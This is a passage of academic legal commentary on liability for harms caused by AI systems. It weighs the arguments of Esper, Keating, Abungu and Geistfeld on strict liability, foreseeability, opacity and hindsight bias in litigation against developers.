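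Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, whom Abungu relies on elsewhere, object that people can't take precautions against harm they can't foresee, so making them pay for it won't make them more careful. Abungu replies that injured people also need access to compensation, and that liability may encourage developers to build more transparent systems. Geistfeld is sceptical of holding companies that sell AI strictly liable, because he thinks supporters of strict liability overlook how much it would raise the cost of compensating injuries through insurance.

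Opacity can help defendants and hindsight bias can help plaintiffs, but the two effects won't necessarily cancel out. A developer can use opacity to persuade a judge to dismiss a claim before trial, even when it could cheaply have prevented the harm. Hindsight bias affects the claims that survive, including some against developers that took reasonable care. The patient in Abungu's hospital example gets nothing if the judge dismisses the case, and an unjustified verdict against another company would not compensate the patient's family.
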